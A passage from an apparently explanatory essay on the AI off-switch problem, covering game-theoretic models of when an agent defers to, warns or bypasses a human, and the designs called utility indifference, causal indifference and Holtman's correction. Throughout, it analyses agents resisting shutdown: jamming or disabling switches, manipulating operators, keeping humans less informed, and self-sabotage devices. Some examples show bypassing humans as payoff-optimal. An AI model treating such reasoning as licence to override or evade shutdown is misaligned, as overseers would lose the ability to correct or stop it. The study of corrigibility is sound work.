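In the original version of the Monday case, a warning only brings deferring level with acting, at 7. But suppose the agent follows the advice to consider worse possibilities. It now gives a 1 per cent chance to the software exposing patients' records, at a loss of 100, and 89 per cent to the software being suitable. With h still at 30, its options are worth:

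| Agent's move | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Finish regardless | 8.9 − 2 − 1 = 5.9 |
| Defer without a warning | 8.9 − 0.11 × 30 = 5.6 |
| Warn the manager, then defer | 8.9 − 2 − 0.01 × 30 = 6.6 |

The agent would bypass her if it couldn't speak to her, but since it can, its best option is to warn her. She then puts up with software that is merely unsuitable, but still stops the move if it would expose the records. Bypassing her would remove that protection. More generally, warning is better than bypassing whenever there is some chance that U_a is below −h, provided that the warning itself doesn't reduce utility by too much. In this case, the limit is 0.7.

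The manager also has to treat the warning as information, and in Tong's model communication can fail at this point. In the example, a warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf at speed. The retrieval is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is giving way, which the robot can detect but its operator can't. The operator puts the chance of a bad bracket at 30 per cent, so to her the retrieval looks worth 49 on average. The robot can ask her to step in, at a cost of 100.

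If she assumes the request carries no information about the shelf, she keeps her estimate of 49 and lets the robot proceed. The robot expects this, so it doesn't ask, and the load comes down. If they both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a bad bracket, she infers from the request that there is one and stops the retrieval.

Under that shared understanding, Tong proves that a robot that has found a bad bracket should ask if the probability that the operator minds the damage is above a threshold:

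cost of asking / (harm avoided − cost of stepping in)

With no cost of stepping in, this is 100/840, or about 0.12. With a cost of 600, it is 100/240, or about 0.42, and at 740 or more, asking is never worthwhile. The cost of stepping in works much like h in this example, except that Tong's operator incurs it whenever she steps in, even if she then lets the robot carry on.

The same goes for warnings about h. If the clinic's agent says that stopping would be disastrous every time the manager reaches for the switch, she learns nothing from hearing it on the Monday. The warning has to be rare, and she has to know that the agent gives it only when h is large. The warning is also more awkward than the warehouse robot's message, because it gives her a reason to leave the agent running. A warning she can't check raises further problems, which Garber and colleagues' version of the game helps to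 explain.

### Asking before stopping becomes costly

The agent can also avoid much of the problem by asking earlier. Before it has moved any appointments, h is 0, and the original result applies. If the manager already knows whether the software suits the clinic, asking her on Friday is worth 9, however large h would be on Monday.

She may not know on the Friday whether the software is suitable. Suppose she has only an even chance of spotting unsuitable software then, and approves the move unless she spots a problem. Asking her on the Friday but ignoring any stop on the Sunday is worth 9 − 0.05 × 20 = 8. This is better than neither asking nor allowing a stop, which is worth 7, but worse than only allowing a stop on the Sunday, which is worth 8.5. Asking on the Friday and allowing a stop on the Sunday is worth 8.75.

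On the Monday, the early question reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Once the manager has approved the software, the agent's probability that the software is unsuitable falls from 0.1 to about 0.05, so the expected loss from deferring to a manager who overlooks h falls from 1 to about 0.53. The remaining loss still gives the agent a reason to bypass her unless it can warn her.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) offers some evidence that agents can learn when to ask. It extends the off-switch game to many steps. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, and the human either trusts or oversees it. Asking and overseeing can both have costs. The human can't override an action unless the agent has asked, so asking too late doesn't help.

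Overman and Bayati tested this in a simulated grid where the agent's usual route crossed lava. The human knew nothing about the goal and, when she intervened, chose at random among the moves that avoided the lava. Although the two players learned separately, the agent learned to ask as it approached the lava and to act alone elsewhere, and it finished the task without entering the lava. They also trained two 30-billion-parameter language models to play the two roles in tool-use tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and report fewer safety violations. In both settings, though, the designers had penalized the dangerous outcome. To learn to ask before h rises, an agent would need a similar signal about half-finished work.

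The right moment can come very early. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer changes as an agent works. They gave language-model agents 84 tasks with a piece of information missing, and supplied it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the expected number of actions. They expected the value of the information to fall as the agent committed itself:

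value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing information. The limit assumes that the agent can't undo those actions.

In one set of short tool-use tasks, some agents started without knowing the goal. Those told it after 10 per cent of the work had a 0.78 chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, compared with 0.80 for agents that knew it from the start and 0.40 for agents that were never told. Agents told after 30 per cent of the work scored 0.50, and by 70 per cent, being told no longer helped. When agents instead did not know which data to use, being told still helped somewhat until about halfway. Agents told at 90 per cent did worse than those never told, scoring 0.25 against 0.33. Some of these averages come from small groups of tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

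Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, with its first question on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Models newer than these, which date from late 2025, may do better. The experiments measured lost information rather than the harm of being stopped, but both come from actions the agent can't undo. An agent that first asks about its goal halfway through has probably also passed the point where it could be stopped without harm.

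Some reasons for stopping arise only after the agent has asked. The woman with the car might approve the new policy in the morning and switch the agent off at noon because her laptop is overheating. Asking her about insurance earlier wouldn't have prevented the shutdown, so the agent would have to warn her at noon that she has no cover.

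## When the agent knows of a harm that the human cannot see

If a human overlooks h, a warning can correct the mistake. But even a human who reasons perfectly may still stop an agent at the wrong moment, because the agent can see something she can't. Garber and colleagues designed the partially observable off-switch game for such cases. They think these cases matter because the agents that would be hardest to switch off may also have more sensors and faster computation than the people in charge of them.

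### Who sees what

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the agent knows, and her own preferences as well. In the new version, each player sees only part of the situation:

1. Chance picks a state of the world, S, and each player makes a private observation that depends on it.
2. The players make the usual moves of the off-switch game.
3. Both players receive u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it doesn't.

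A policy is a rule that gives a player's move for each observation the player might make. Garber and colleagues call a pair of policies optimal if no other pair has a higher expected payoff. In effect, the human and the agent agree on the best possible plan before the game but can't talk once it begins.

In their main example, a woman wants to delete some files, and the agent has written code to do it. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The code works on only one of the two, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

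| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, whereas legacy code on the newer one only fails to delete the files. If the agent always defers, a human with version 1.0 refuses, because the payoff is equally likely to be 3 or −5. A human with version 2.0 agrees, because the payoff is equally likely to be −1 or 5. Refusal gives 0 and each outcome after agreement has probability 1/4, so the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

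The agent does better if it runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern. The woman keeps the same rule, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the most any plan can achieve. So the agent bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time, because she can't tell legacy code from modern code and would therefore refuse legacy code on version 1.0, where it works.

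Garber and colleagues argue that there is reason to worry when the agent sometimes bypasses the human, even if its plan is the best one for her according to the payoff function. That function may not capture everything she wants. It may only be the one that comes closest to explaining her choices, in which case an agent that avoids shutdown to maximise it could be acting against her interests.

The conflict disappears in two cases. If the agent's observation gives no information about the state beyond what the human's gives, as in the original game, there is an optimal plan in which the agent always defers. If the human's observation adds nothing to the agent's, there is an optimal plan in which the agent never defers. Both results hold even if neither player knows the whole state.

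### More information can mean less deference

These two extremes suggest that an agent should defer more as the human learns more, or as the agent knows less. Garber and colleagues show that neither is always true.

In a second version of the file example, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
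| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the woman can see only the first digit of her version number. In the optimal plan, the agent always defers and she agrees only if the digit is 2, for an expected payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, the optimal plan is for the agent to run type A without asking and defer only on type B. She then refuses type B only if her version is 1.0. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, but the agent defers half as often.

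Their example of a less informed agent is an assistant that fixes bugs. Its fixes are worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice programmer, depending on whether the code has few, some or many bugs. To an expert, they are worth −4, −1 or 2, because the assistant sometimes introduces new bugs. Only the programmer knows her own skill. An assistant that can tell the three cases apart defers unless there are many bugs. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it defers only when there are few, because in the other two cases fixing an expert's bugs without asking loses 1 or gains 2, which is positive on average.

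So the earlier remedy, making the agent less certain, can backfire when the agent loses information it would have used to decide when to ask.

Giving either player more information, or letting them exchange messages before they move, never lowers the expected payoff of the optimal plan, as long as both players adjust. If the agent can report everything it has observed, there is again an optimal plan in which it always defers. In the first file example, a one-word message from the agent about the code would be enough. The code would then run only where it works, and the payoff would rise from 7/4 to (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

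A more limited channel can reduce deference. According to Garber and colleagues, one extra message can make an agent that always defers almost never defer. An earlier version of the paper, *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), gives an example. The agent sees X, Y or Z. X and Y each have probability p, and Z has probability 1 − 2p. The human sees a number from 1 to 4, all equally likely. The table gives each payoff multiplied by the probability of its column, so the expected payoff is the sum of the cells in which the action goes ahead, divided by 4.

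| Human sees | Agent sees X | Agent sees Y | Agent sees Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without messages, the agent always defers and the human agrees only when she sees a 4, for a payoff of 7.5. With two messages, the agent can use one for X and the other for Y, where a mistake greatly reduces the payoff. That leaves no message for Z, so it acts alone there. The payoff rises to 9.75, but the agent defers with probability 2p, which can be as small as we like. With three messages, the agent can once again always defer, and the payoff is 10.25.

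With these figures, the agent could also get 9.75 by always deferring and sending the same message for both X and Z. Raising the 1 in the table to 1.5 makes acting alone strictly better, so the conclusion still holds.

All this assumes the human understands what the agent's silence or deference implies. Garber and colleagues prove that finding the optimal plan is computationally hard in general, so real people may well not follow it. They therefore also study a human who ignores the agent's choice to defer and goes only by what she sees herself. Here too, the agent can defer less when the human has more information or the agent has less.

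### Private knowledge of the cost of stopping

u_o(S) can vary with the state, but the worked examples set it to 0, so the agent's private knowledge in them is always about the action. We can return to the clinic to see what happens when the agent instead knows that stopping would cause harm.

Suppose the manager now knows whether the new booking software suits the clinic, and understands that stopping the agent may be costly. What she can't see is how far the move has got. Either the agent hasn't moved any appointments, and h is 0, or it has split them between the two systems, and h is 30. To her, these are equally likely, whereas the agent knows which is true. Finishing is better than halting by these amounts:

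| | Nothing moved (h = 0) | Appointments split (h = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Software suits the clinic | 10 | 40 |
| Software doesn't suit it | −20 | 10 |

If the agent always defers, a manager with unsuitable software will stop it, because finishing is 20 worse than stopping when nothing has moved and 10 better when something has, which averages to −5. As before, the software is suitable with probability 0.9, so always deferring is worth 9 − 0.1 × 15 = 7.5. Deferring only when nothing has moved, and otherwise finishing even if told to stop, is worth 9 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, the most any plan can achieve. The agent therefore has a reason to bypass the manager, even though the manager makes no mistake and knows the average harm from stopping.

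Private knowledge about an action can count for or against it, but private knowledge that stopping would cause harm only favours carrying on, because it raises every number in its column by h. Once all the numbers in a column are positive, nothing the human knows could make stopping the better choice, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring her. When the agent does defer, the human learns that stopping is harmless, but her switch works only when the agent thinks she can safely use it.

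### When the private knowledge is the human's

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study the reverse case, in which the human knows her own tastes and the agent doesn't. In a signalling game, one player knows something that the other doesn't and sends a message about it. Here the human's message is a list of choices. In their example, she wants a good risotto and tells the agent that she prefers, say, 6.5 units of butter to 3.5.

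The agent uses these choices to estimate how much she would like any recipe, and how uncertain that estimate is. It then considers a new recipe and has the same three moves as in the off-switch game. Switching the agent off gives her the best recipe she already knows, whose value the agent must also estimate.

The human is boundedly rational, meaning she sometimes picks the worse of two recipes, mostly when they are almost equally good. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to her is never the best choice for an agent that is certain of her tastes, because the agent already knows which recipe is better and her errors can only do harm. An uncertain agent may defer, depending on how its uncertainty compares with her error rate.

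They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the agent learned from 30 error-prone choices. An agent that kept only its best estimate, much as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. They conclude that designers should avoid models that don't represent uncertainty.

This model contains no harm that the human can't see, because she knows both recipes. But switching the agent off halfway through cooking would leave her with half-cooked rice instead of her usual risotto. If the agent alone knew that the rice was already in the pan, it would have to tell her, but in this game only she can send messages.

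Benavoli and colleagues also point out that an agent without uncertainty never defers to a boundedly rational human even if its estimate is wrong.

### The agent that is confident and wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) analyzes a small game in which the designers may have made a programming error. The agent chooses between a safe plan, worth 1 to the human, and a risky plan, equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which value is correct. She recommends a plan, and the agent treats her recommendation as evidence about what she wants.

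The risky plan's true value is 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1. The agent has this formula with probability 0.9. Otherwise, it has a sign error it does not suspect and uses 2 + 52θ. The faulty agent values the risky plan at either 2 or 54, and both are higher than the safe plan's value. It learns only about θ from the human's recommendation, so no recommendation can change its choice.

The error coincides with the harmful value of θ in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. The human can't get more than 2 in any other case, so her expected payoff is negative whatever she does.

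Carey then adds a point on the risky path where the human can order a shutdown, which is worth 0 to her. This helps only if the designers hard-code the agent to obey, because the faulty agent otherwise ignores the order. If the agent must obey, the human can recommend the safe plan and order a shutdown if the agent takes the risky path anyway. She gets 1 from a working agent and 0 from a faulty one, so her expected value is 0.9.

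However, if a route to the same goal avoids the button, the faulty agent takes it, because its faulty formula implies that a sensible human would never want to stop it, and it knows that people sometimes give the wrong order by accident. The expected value is negative again. Carey also considers a large reward for shutting down, but this makes the working agent shut down too, so the game is worth 0.

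The policy is worth 0.9 only if shutdown is harmless. If stopping the faulty agent on the risky path does harm h, the same policy is worth 0.9 − 0.1h, which is negative once h exceeds 9. When θ is 1, ordering the shutdown is still right for any h below 50, because not ordering it yields −50.

Carey argues that errors of this kind are realistic. The theorem about deferring to a rational human assumes that the agent has the right model of what she might want. To guarantee that, designers would have to make the agent uncertain about everything that could matter. But people want a shutdown button in case something in the design is wrong. Carey therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module that designers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The agent must also have no incentive to remove the module.

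### Telling a correct forecast from a mistaken one

Garber and colleagues' agent and Carey's agent together pose a dilemma, though neither paper compares them. Suppose the clinic's agent correctly sees that the appointments are split. Another clinic's agent has a bug that makes it believe its appointments are split when it hasn't moved any. Both managers press the switch, but both agents foresee chaos at the front desk and finish the job. If asked, the agents give the same reason, even though only the first has spared its clinic a bad morning and the second clinic's manager was right to stop the agent.

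Telling the agents to overrule people only when their forecasts are correct doesn't help, because the second agent is as confident as the first. An agent's check on itself may have the same flaw. Milli and colleagues proposed that an agent obey for a trial period and see whether its model predicts the human's orders. Carey replies that an agent that can't tell two actions apart would pass this test. It would see the human choose what looks like the same action every time, predict that choice perfectly, and then carry out the wrong action.

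Suppose that people press an off switch 100 times. In 5 cases, stopping is 30 units worse than carrying on, because of a harm that only the agent can see. In the other 95, stopping is 50 units better. The agent recognises all 5 harmful stops, but also wrongly forecasts harm in 10 per cent of the other cases, the same rate as Carey's sign error. If it overrules people whenever it forecasts harm, it does so 14.5 times on average and is right in about a third of those cases.

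An agent that always obeys loses 5 × 30 = 150 over the 100 presses, while one that overrules people loses 9.5 × 50 = 475. The overruling agent would need a false alarm rate below about 3 per cent to do better than the obedient one. This result depends on the stakes. If people usually pressed for minor reasons, so that blocking a good stop lost only 10, overruling them would lose 95 and would be the better policy.

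Nobody knows the false alarm rate of a new agent. An average rate is probably too optimistic because people are more likely to press the switch when the agent is malfunctioning, which is also when its forecasts are least reliable.

### Would a better-informed human solve the problem?

The obvious reply is that the human should know what the agent knows. If the manager could see whether the appointments were split, she would let the agent finish when they were and stop it when they weren't. The results on communication support this reply, since they show that an agent that can pass on everything it knows can always defer to the human.

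Partial information is less reliable, as the file examples show. Garber and colleagues also have an example in which better information makes things worse for a human who infers nothing from the agent's choice to defer. Of three equally likely situations, the action is worth 1 in the first, either 2 or −3 in the second, and −4 in the third. Only the agent knows which value the second would have. A human who can tell all three apart agrees only in the first, because the second averages −0.5, and the expected payoff is 1/3. If she can't tell the first from the second, she agrees in both. The agent then switches itself off whenever it sees that the second would be worth −3, whichever situation they are in. This raises the expected payoff to 1/2, so the agent has an incentive to keep her less informed.

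The human also has to be able to judge what the agent tells her. In another example from Tong, a chief executive with no technical background supervises a coding agent. The agent has found that its planned change to the login system will expose a hidden timing fault. The executive can see login failures and user complaints but can't check the code. If the agent told her that stopping halfway would lock out every customer, she would have to take its word for it.

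A track record might help. In Tong's model, the human gradually learns whether the agent's proposals are safe by watching what happens when it carries them out. Warnings about stopping are harder to test. If she heeds a warning and lets the agent finish, she doesn't see what stopping would have done. To find out, she has to sometimes stop the agent despite its warning, or have another way to check.

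The source of the information therefore matters more than the amount. If it all comes from the agent, the human inherits the agent's errors. A manager who checks the appointment database herself, or calls the front desk, has evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's forecast.

In the example with 100 presses, suppose the agent warns people instead of overruling them, and they heed a warning only if an independent check confirms it. If the check confirms 90 per cent of the correct warnings and 10 per cent of the mistaken ones, the expected loss is 0.5 × 30 + 0.95 × 50 = 62.5. This is less than half the loss from an agent that always obeys and never warns. But if the only check is to ask the agent again, it will confirm every warning, and the loss goes back up to 475.

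## How utility indifference treats the harm of being stopped

An agent in the off-switch game uses its forecast of the harm of being stopped to decide whether to let a person stop it, so a mistaken forecast can lead it to resist when it should be stopped. Utility indifference removes the forecast from that decision. The designers add enough utility to offset whatever the agent would lose by being stopped, so it gains nothing by resisting.

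### Armstrong's explosives

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with a thought experiment about an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. Someone sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow the AI up at the first sign that it is turning against people. This is little protection against a very clever AI, which can first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if the AI valued its own destruction as highly as success, seizing the explosives would only complicate its plan. It would probably leave them alone, and the person could still set them off.

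Designers can't simply give destruction the same utility as a successful revolt. They would need to know what a revolt was worth to the AI, and if they knew that, they could rule it out directly. Armstrong's solution is to make the explosives depend on a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that almost always sets them off. Just before the event, the AI's history can continue in two ways. Let U₁ be the average utility of the futures in which the explosives go off, and U₀ the average of those in which they fail. In every future with an explosion, the AI's utility u becomes:

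v = u − U₁ + U₀

If U₁ is −50 and U₀ is 20, the correction adds 70 to every future with an explosion. Both averages are then 20, so the AI is indifferent to how likely an explosion is. Armstrong proves that this probability doesn't affect its decisions before the event. The correction offsets everything that u counts against an explosion, which would include damage to the houses next door if u counted it.

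Armstrong prefers a quantum event because its probability stays constant. If the AI became certain that the explosives would go off, it would have no futures left from which to calculate U₀, and the correction would involve dividing zero by zero. He also warns that an AI that redesigns itself might undermine its indifference, for instance by raising the utility of a revolt in situations the correction doesn't cover.

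### Why no fixed payoff is neutral

A person's decision to press a shutdown button, unlike a quantum event, can depend on what the agent does. In the three-step model, an agent therefore jams the button if its shutdown reward is too low and provokes a press if the reward is too high. Soares and colleagues prove these results as Theorems 1 and 2, and their proof of Theorem 1 shows how low the reward must be for the agent to jam the button.

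The agent in the earlier example expected 10 from its task, faced an even chance of a press and could jam the button at a cost of 1. It does so if the reward is below:

9 − 1 × 0.5/0.5 = 8

The 9 is the value of the task minus the cost of jamming. The second term is that cost multiplied by the original chance of no press and divided by the amount jamming adds to this chance.

Suppose the agent can also alarm the programmers, which raises the chance of a press to 0.9 and again lowers the value of the task by 1. By the same reasoning, it does this if the reward is above 10.25. The agent uses neither trick if the reward is between 8 and 10.25. If each trick lowered the task's value by only 0.1, this range would shrink to between 9.8 and 10.025. The less the agent loses by manipulating people, the more closely the reward has to match the value of the task.

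A shutdown payoff of zero is neutral only for an agent that expects a payoff of roughly zero from its task. An agent that expects 10 has a reason to disable the shutdown button, and one that expects −10 has a reason to get it pressed.

Harm from stopping can also push the payoff out of the safe range. Suppose shutdown is worth 10 when the task begins, but stopping halfway does 12 units of damage, which U_S counts. Shutdown is then worth −2, and the agent jams the button. Soares and colleagues point out that winning the lottery would have the same effect, because the agent would have more to lose.

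### The compensation term

To keep the agent indifferent, Soares and colleagues use a variation on Armstrong's correction that changes with the agent's prospects. The agent scores U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + θ if somebody does. The compensation term, θ, depends on the agent's first action, a:

θ(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

The first part gives the agent what it would have expected without a press, so it has no reason to prevent one. The second part takes away what it expects to score under U_S, so it has no reason to cause one. The agent's total expected utility is:

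E[U; a] = P(not pressed) × E[U_N | not pressed; a] + P(pressed) × (E[U_S | pressed; a] + θ(a))

When we substitute for θ, the two U_S terms in the last bracket cancel and leave E[U_N | not pressed; a]. The agent therefore expects the same amount in both cases. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, the total is:

E[U; a] = E[U_N | not pressed; a]

So the agent chooses its first action as if it knew that nobody would press the button.

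If halting does harm h, and U_S is −h after a press, then the compensation θ is E[U_N | not pressed; a] + h. The added h offsets the harm, so an agent that correctly foresees the harm gains no reason to avoid being stopped. Neither does an agent that foresees harm by mistake, like the one with a bug that makes it think a clinic's appointments are split between two systems. This is an advantage for designers who can't tell the two agents apart.

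However, utility indifference gives the agent no reason to make itself safe to stop. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent is about to start a construction project and will write the software that controls the heavy machinery. It could program the machines to stop safely on a shutdown command, but it won't spend any time or computing power on this, however little it would take and however heavily U_S penalises machines that keep running.

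The paper's Theorem 6 states the general result that the agent prefers an action that is even slightly better by U_N, no matter how much worse it is by U_S. Suppose a shortcut gains 0.01 on the task and adds 1,000 to the harm of being stopped. It raises θ by 1,000.01, so the agent expects to gain 0.01 whether or not anyone presses the button.

After someone presses the shutdown button, the agent can no longer change θ, so it does whatever scores best under U_S. If U_S counts damage, the agent does what it can to limit the damage. But by then, the machines may be running on software that ignores shutdown commands.

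Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work, traces the problem to the minus sign in front of U_S in θ and offers the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." Over a series of decisions, an agent that doesn't plan for the recalculation of θ will disapprove of its future self's choices. An agent that does plan for it ignores U_S, and if it can rewrite its own code, it has no reason to keep its shutdown function.

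### Stops that the agent arranges itself

The harm a stop would do gives an indifferent agent no reason to resist being stopped, but the agent can still have other reasons to cause or prevent a stop. Its total utility depends on what it expects if nobody presses the button, and it can raise that expectation by making sure somebody presses the button when things go badly.

Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected utility given no press is 10, and it builds the arm.

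Harm caused by stopping doesn't change this calculation. Suppose pressing the button at that moment leaves a crane unattended and causes damage of 100. Since θ compensates for the damage, the arm is still worth 10 to the agent, and the agent causes the damage half the time. An agent that can't reach the button might instead commit itself to behaving destructively after bad news, so that its programmers press the button.

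Conversely, if the programmers tend to press the button after something the agent considers very good news, the agent has an incentive to change that tendency. Soares and colleagues suggest that a different kind of reasoning about the button might remove these incentives.

### Causal indifference

A simple approach is to fix the weight of each case, for example 0.75 for U_N without a press and 0.25 for U_S with one. The agent then cares about both cases and gains nothing by changing the real probability of a press. But Arbital points out that the coin problem remains. Suppose an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, and the agent commits to pressing the button only if it hits. If the button isn't pressed, the asteroid must have missed, so the agent treats its commitment as a way to make the asteroid miss.

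The researchers Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed a remedy that distinguishes learning that something has happened from making it happen. E[U_N | not pressed] is the value of U_N we would expect after learning that nobody pressed the button, which could also be evidence that the asteroid missed. E[U_N | do(not pressed)] is the value we would expect if something from outside the situation held the button up, which would give us no evidence about the asteroid.

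*Human Control* describes a method of this kind, called causal indifference, and credits it to Taylor (2016). The agent chooses the plan with the highest value of:

E[U_N | do(not pressed)] + E[U_S | do(pressed)]

*Human Control* also presents utility indifference as an algorithm, but the last line of the algorithm contains an error. After a press, it scores the agent by U_N plus the compensation, whereas the method requires U_S in place of U_N. An agent following the printed version would carry on with its task after being told to stop.

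With causal indifference, the agent in the coin example gains nothing from the arm. Holding the button up doesn't affect the coin, so the first term is 5 either way. More generally, the agent has no reason to influence the person at the button, because neither term depends on how likely she is to press it.

U_S cancels out under utility indifference, but here it doesn't, so the agent prepares for a stop. It has a reason to write software that can halt the heavy machinery and to avoid creating other agents that won't shut down.

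*Human Control* notes that causal indifference gives the agent no incentive to inform the human properly. The agent won't go to any trouble to warn her about the harm of stopping it if the only benefit is that she decides not to press the button. It may still tell her about the danger if this would limit the damage after a stop. For example, if she knows that her car insurance has lapsed, she can take the bus.

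According to Arbital, the agent may also misbehave because it ignores real connections between the button and the rest of the world. People may mostly press a shutdown button in emergencies, when nobody is free to clean up afterwards. But when the agent estimates the effects of a press, it assumes that a press is no more likely in an emergency than at any other time. It may therefore underestimate the harm a typical stop would do.

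### A fast method and a staged method

The following example is original, not a published result. A school asks an agent to move its pupils' records, including allergies and emergency contacts, to a new database. The agent can use either of two methods:

- The fast method deletes the old records as it goes. It is worth 10 if the agent finishes, but a stop partway through does damage of 100.
- The staged method keeps the old database until the new one is complete. It takes longer, so it is worth 9, but a stop does no damage.

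The head teacher will, with probability 0.2, stop the agent partway through for a reason unrelated to the records. The agent can prevent this by disabling the switch, but doing so delays the task, which lowers the agent's utility by 0.5.

A plain maximiser counts both the value of the task and the damage. The fast method has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and the staged method has one of 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. The maximiser therefore disables the switch and uses the fast method, which gives 9.5.

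The table gives the value each kind of agent assigns to its options. For the causally indifferent agents, I take disabling the switch to mean locking it away, so the switch still works if something presses it.

| Agent | Fast | Staged | Fast, switch disabled | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain maximiser | −12 | 7.2 | 9.5 | Disables the switch |
| Utility indifference | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | Fast |
| Causal indifference, U_S counts the damage | −90 | 9 | −90.5 | Staged |
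| Causal indifference, U_S scores only being off | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | Fast |

The agent with utility indifference leaves the switch alone, because it would lose 0.5 by disabling it and gain nothing. But it also uses the fast method, since the damage cancels out of its calculation. The school's expected payoff is −12, so it would have been better off without the agent.

If U_S counts the damage from a stop, the causally indifferent agent works in stages, because it values the fast method at 10 − 100 = −90 and the staged method at 9 + 0 = 9. If U_S counts only whether the agent is off, a stop is worth the same with either method, so the agent chooses the fast one. *Human Control* uses the second kind of U_S, which is 0 if the agent shuts down and −k if it doesn't, so its proof needs a separate assumption that stopping the agent is harmless.

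On these figures, the plain maximiser does best for the school, with 9.5 compared with 7.2 for the staged method. Giving up 2.3 to have a switch that works is worthwhile if the head teacher might also press it because of a serious fault that the agent doesn't know about.

The causally indifferent agent gives both cases equal weight, however unlikely a stop is. If the chance of a stop were only 1 in 1,000, the fast method would be worth about 9.9 to the school and the staged method about 9.0, but the agent would still work in stages. If only the fast method were available, it would do nothing. Designers could give the pressed case less weight, but the agent would still choose the staged method if that weight were above 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

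### Holtman's correction

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) extends utility indifference to agents that make many decisions in a row. Its simulated agent runs a car factory. At each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby people to press a button earlier or later. A petrol car is worth 2 before the button is pressed and −2 afterwards, and an electric car is always worth 1. Without lobbying, people press the button after six steps. The button changes which cars the agent should build but does not switch the agent off.

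Without compensation, the agent lobbies to delay the button press whenever lobbying has any effect. Holtman's correction gives the agent compensation when the button is pressed, equal to the highest utility it could still have expected under U_N minus the highest it can now expect under U_S. With this correction, the agent did not lobby at any of the five levels of lobbying power he compared.

Holtman calculates the compensation from the situation after the press, so he doesn't need to work out what the agent would have expected given no press. This avoids dividing by zero when the agent is certain that a press is coming. It also largely removes the incentive to press the button after bad luck. In one of his tests, the agent could gamble one step's production. Winning doubled that production, while losing forfeited it and pressed the button. An agent with a correction based on that of Soares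 and colleagues gambled even with a 30 per cent chance of winning. Holtman's agent ignored the button and gambled only when the odds were at least even.

U_N itself can still give the agent a reason to press or disable the button. When either action raised car production by 1 per cent, Holtman's agent did one or the other. Holtman recommends making both actions physically difficult.

The "utility preservation" in his title refers to the agent's incentive to protect its own reward function, including the part that applies after a press. In his model, this function is part of the world, so the agent or somebody else can change it. After a press, the agent receives its actual score under U_S, plus compensation that subtracts the score that a pure U_S maximiser would expect. How the agent treats the period after a press depends on which of these two scores an action changes:

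- If the agent rewrites its own U_S, it will behave worse by the original U_S after a press. Its actual score falls but the subtracted score stays the same, so it has a reason not to do this.
- If the agent lets the equipment it will need after a press break down, both scores fall by the same amount. It has no reason to protect the equipment.
- If the agent builds a device that sabotages production only when it detects a pure U_S maximiser, only the subtracted score falls. The agent gains compensation, so it has a reason to build the device.

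Holtman discovered the last possibility, which he calls virtual self-sabotage, while trying to prove that his design worked. A revised correction prevents it by calculating the subtracted score without changing the reward function that such a device could detect.

The incentive to protect the reward function is also limited. In one simulation, a visitor offered the agent free petrol cars if it would delete its correction. The agent refused four cars but accepted six. With an extra penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it accepted only when the offer reached 5,006 cars.

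The agent's neglect of equipment is the result most relevant to the harm of being stopped. In another simulation, something was going to disable electric car production at step 10, and the agent could prevent this at step 3 by giving up one petrol car. It didn't, so it built electric cars for only three steps after the button was pressed and then built nothing.

Holtman solves this by adding a penalty to U_N. Before a press, the agent loses 10,000 at each step where the best score it could still reach under U_S is below a threshold, which he sets at 5. This works because the agent plans to maximise U_N, so a penalty there doesn't cancel out. With the penalty, the agent gave up the petrol car and saved the electric production line. When it could build a second assembly line, it also chose one that would obey a stop signal, whereas without the penalty it was indifferent.

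In the school example, designers could penalise any step at which being stopped would score below −10. The agent would then choose the staged method, without gaining a reason to disable the switch. The insurance agent could avoid a similar penalty by buying the new policy before cancelling the old one.

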